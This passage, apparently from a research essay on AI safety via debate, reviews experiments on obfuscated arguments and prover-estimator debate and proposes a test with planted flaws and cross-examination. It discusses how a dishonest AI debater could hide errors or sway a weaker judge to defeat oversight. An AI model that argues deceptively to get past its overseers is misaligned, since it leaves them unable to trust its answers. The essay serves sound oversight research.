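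Each of these debates used a single critique, so none moved down an argument tree. The judges also relied heavily on the critic's opinion. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. A judge like this may reject a wrong answer because the critic calls it wrong, even if the critic can't locate the error, so the experiment could have hidden an obfuscated argument.

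The critic's opinion was useful evidence because the critic was free to agree and gained nothing by lying. In an adversarial game, a critic would object to every answer, as Bob learned to do, and the judge would have to rely on the details of the objection. One commenter on the post said the set-up was more like "a scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate.

Elasky and colleagues write that the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their work, because its theory assumes one argument, one rebuttal and particular limits on computation. This misdescribes the problem, which Barnes and Christiano found in debates with many rounds. A critic could also miss a hidden flaw in a very long program after only one round. The experiment by Elasky and colleagues barely tests for the problem, but that is because the answers were short and the critic was not an adversary.

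### Training a prover and an estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscation, so an attempt to train models to play it should be the most relevant experiment. Guan and Hou tried this with questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words. The prover first claimed that a particular answer was right, and a more capable model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the leaf.

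Both players began as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and trained for up to 100 rounds. The estimator learned in every round from how far its probabilities were from the larger model's rulings, rather than from the game's payoffs. The prover learned only in every fifth round. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no clear rise. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and its average reward stayed mostly below zero. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the eight-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

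Guan and Hou say the failure is structural, not an effect of scale, because the theory's incentives do not translate into something that ordinary training can learn. But they also list small models and limited hardware among the likely causes. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims above them, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent even though it was given the passage. The simplest explanation is that models this small can't sensibly split up a question about a long story, whatever the rewards.

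The experiment also could not show whether the protocol stops obfuscation. Guan and Hou kept the trees shallow, planted no hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. The prover hardly changed, so it had not learned to argue honestly or to hide errors.

### A direct test

A direct test would use argument trees in which the researchers know where the flaw is and the debaters do not. The researchers would tell both debaters that the conclusion is false, as in Barnes and Christiano's examples. One set of trees could reuse the factoring example, with a number the researchers make by multiplying two primes, so that only they know which leaf is false. Obfuscation is certain in this set, so it would check that the test can detect it. Another set could use long programs or derivations with one altered step, where nobody knows in advance how hard the flaw will be to find. The test would also need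 sound arguments of the same length, to measure how often a dishonest debater defeats them by casting doubt.

Before each debate, the researchers would privately ask the honest debater which branch contains the flaw, and repeat the question with larger amounts of computation. They would then run the debate, using their answer key to judge the leaf. If the honest debater loses with a perfect judge, the cause can't be judge hacking. Giving the same transcripts to a weaker model as judge would show how many more debates the honest debater loses to persuasion.

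The depth of the argument tree matters because the chance of a wrong turn grows with each level. Suppose a tree has ten levels with two branches at each split, and the honest debater picks the right branch with the same probability every time. If that probability is 90 per cent, the debater reaches the flaw in about 35 per cent of debates. At 70 per cent, it does so in about 3 per cent, and if it guesses, in about 0.1 per cent. Over 200 debates, these rates would give about 70 successes, about 6, and probably none, so a fairly small experiment could tell the three cases apart. In a tree with only one or two levels, a debater could do well by luck. For arguments whose conclusions can hold despite some errors, the researchers could use the random sampling rule of Li and colleagues as a baseline that a capable critic should beat.

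To test cross-examination, the researchers would run every debate with and without it, and include some dishonest arguments that depend on changing the meaning of a term. If the case against consistency enforcement is right, the results should look like this:

| Dishonest argument | Without cross-examination | With cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the meaning of a term | Often wins | Usually loses |
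| Keeps one meaning and hides a flaw | Usually wins | Usually wins |

The lower right cell is the most important. If cross-examination exposed many hidden flaws as well, the copies' answers would have to contain clues that the logic tree lacks. For example, a model might sound less sure about the steps it had made up to reach its conclusion.

Guan and Hou would leave explicit tests of obfuscation until training is stable, but this test needs no training, since capable models can play the roles from instructions. It would not show whether debaters learn to construct obfuscated arguments. Testing that would require training them on tasks where a program can find the error afterwards, such as long Lean proofs, where the checker reports the step that fails. Researchers could then track whether the dishonest side's errors become harder for its opponent to find as training continues.
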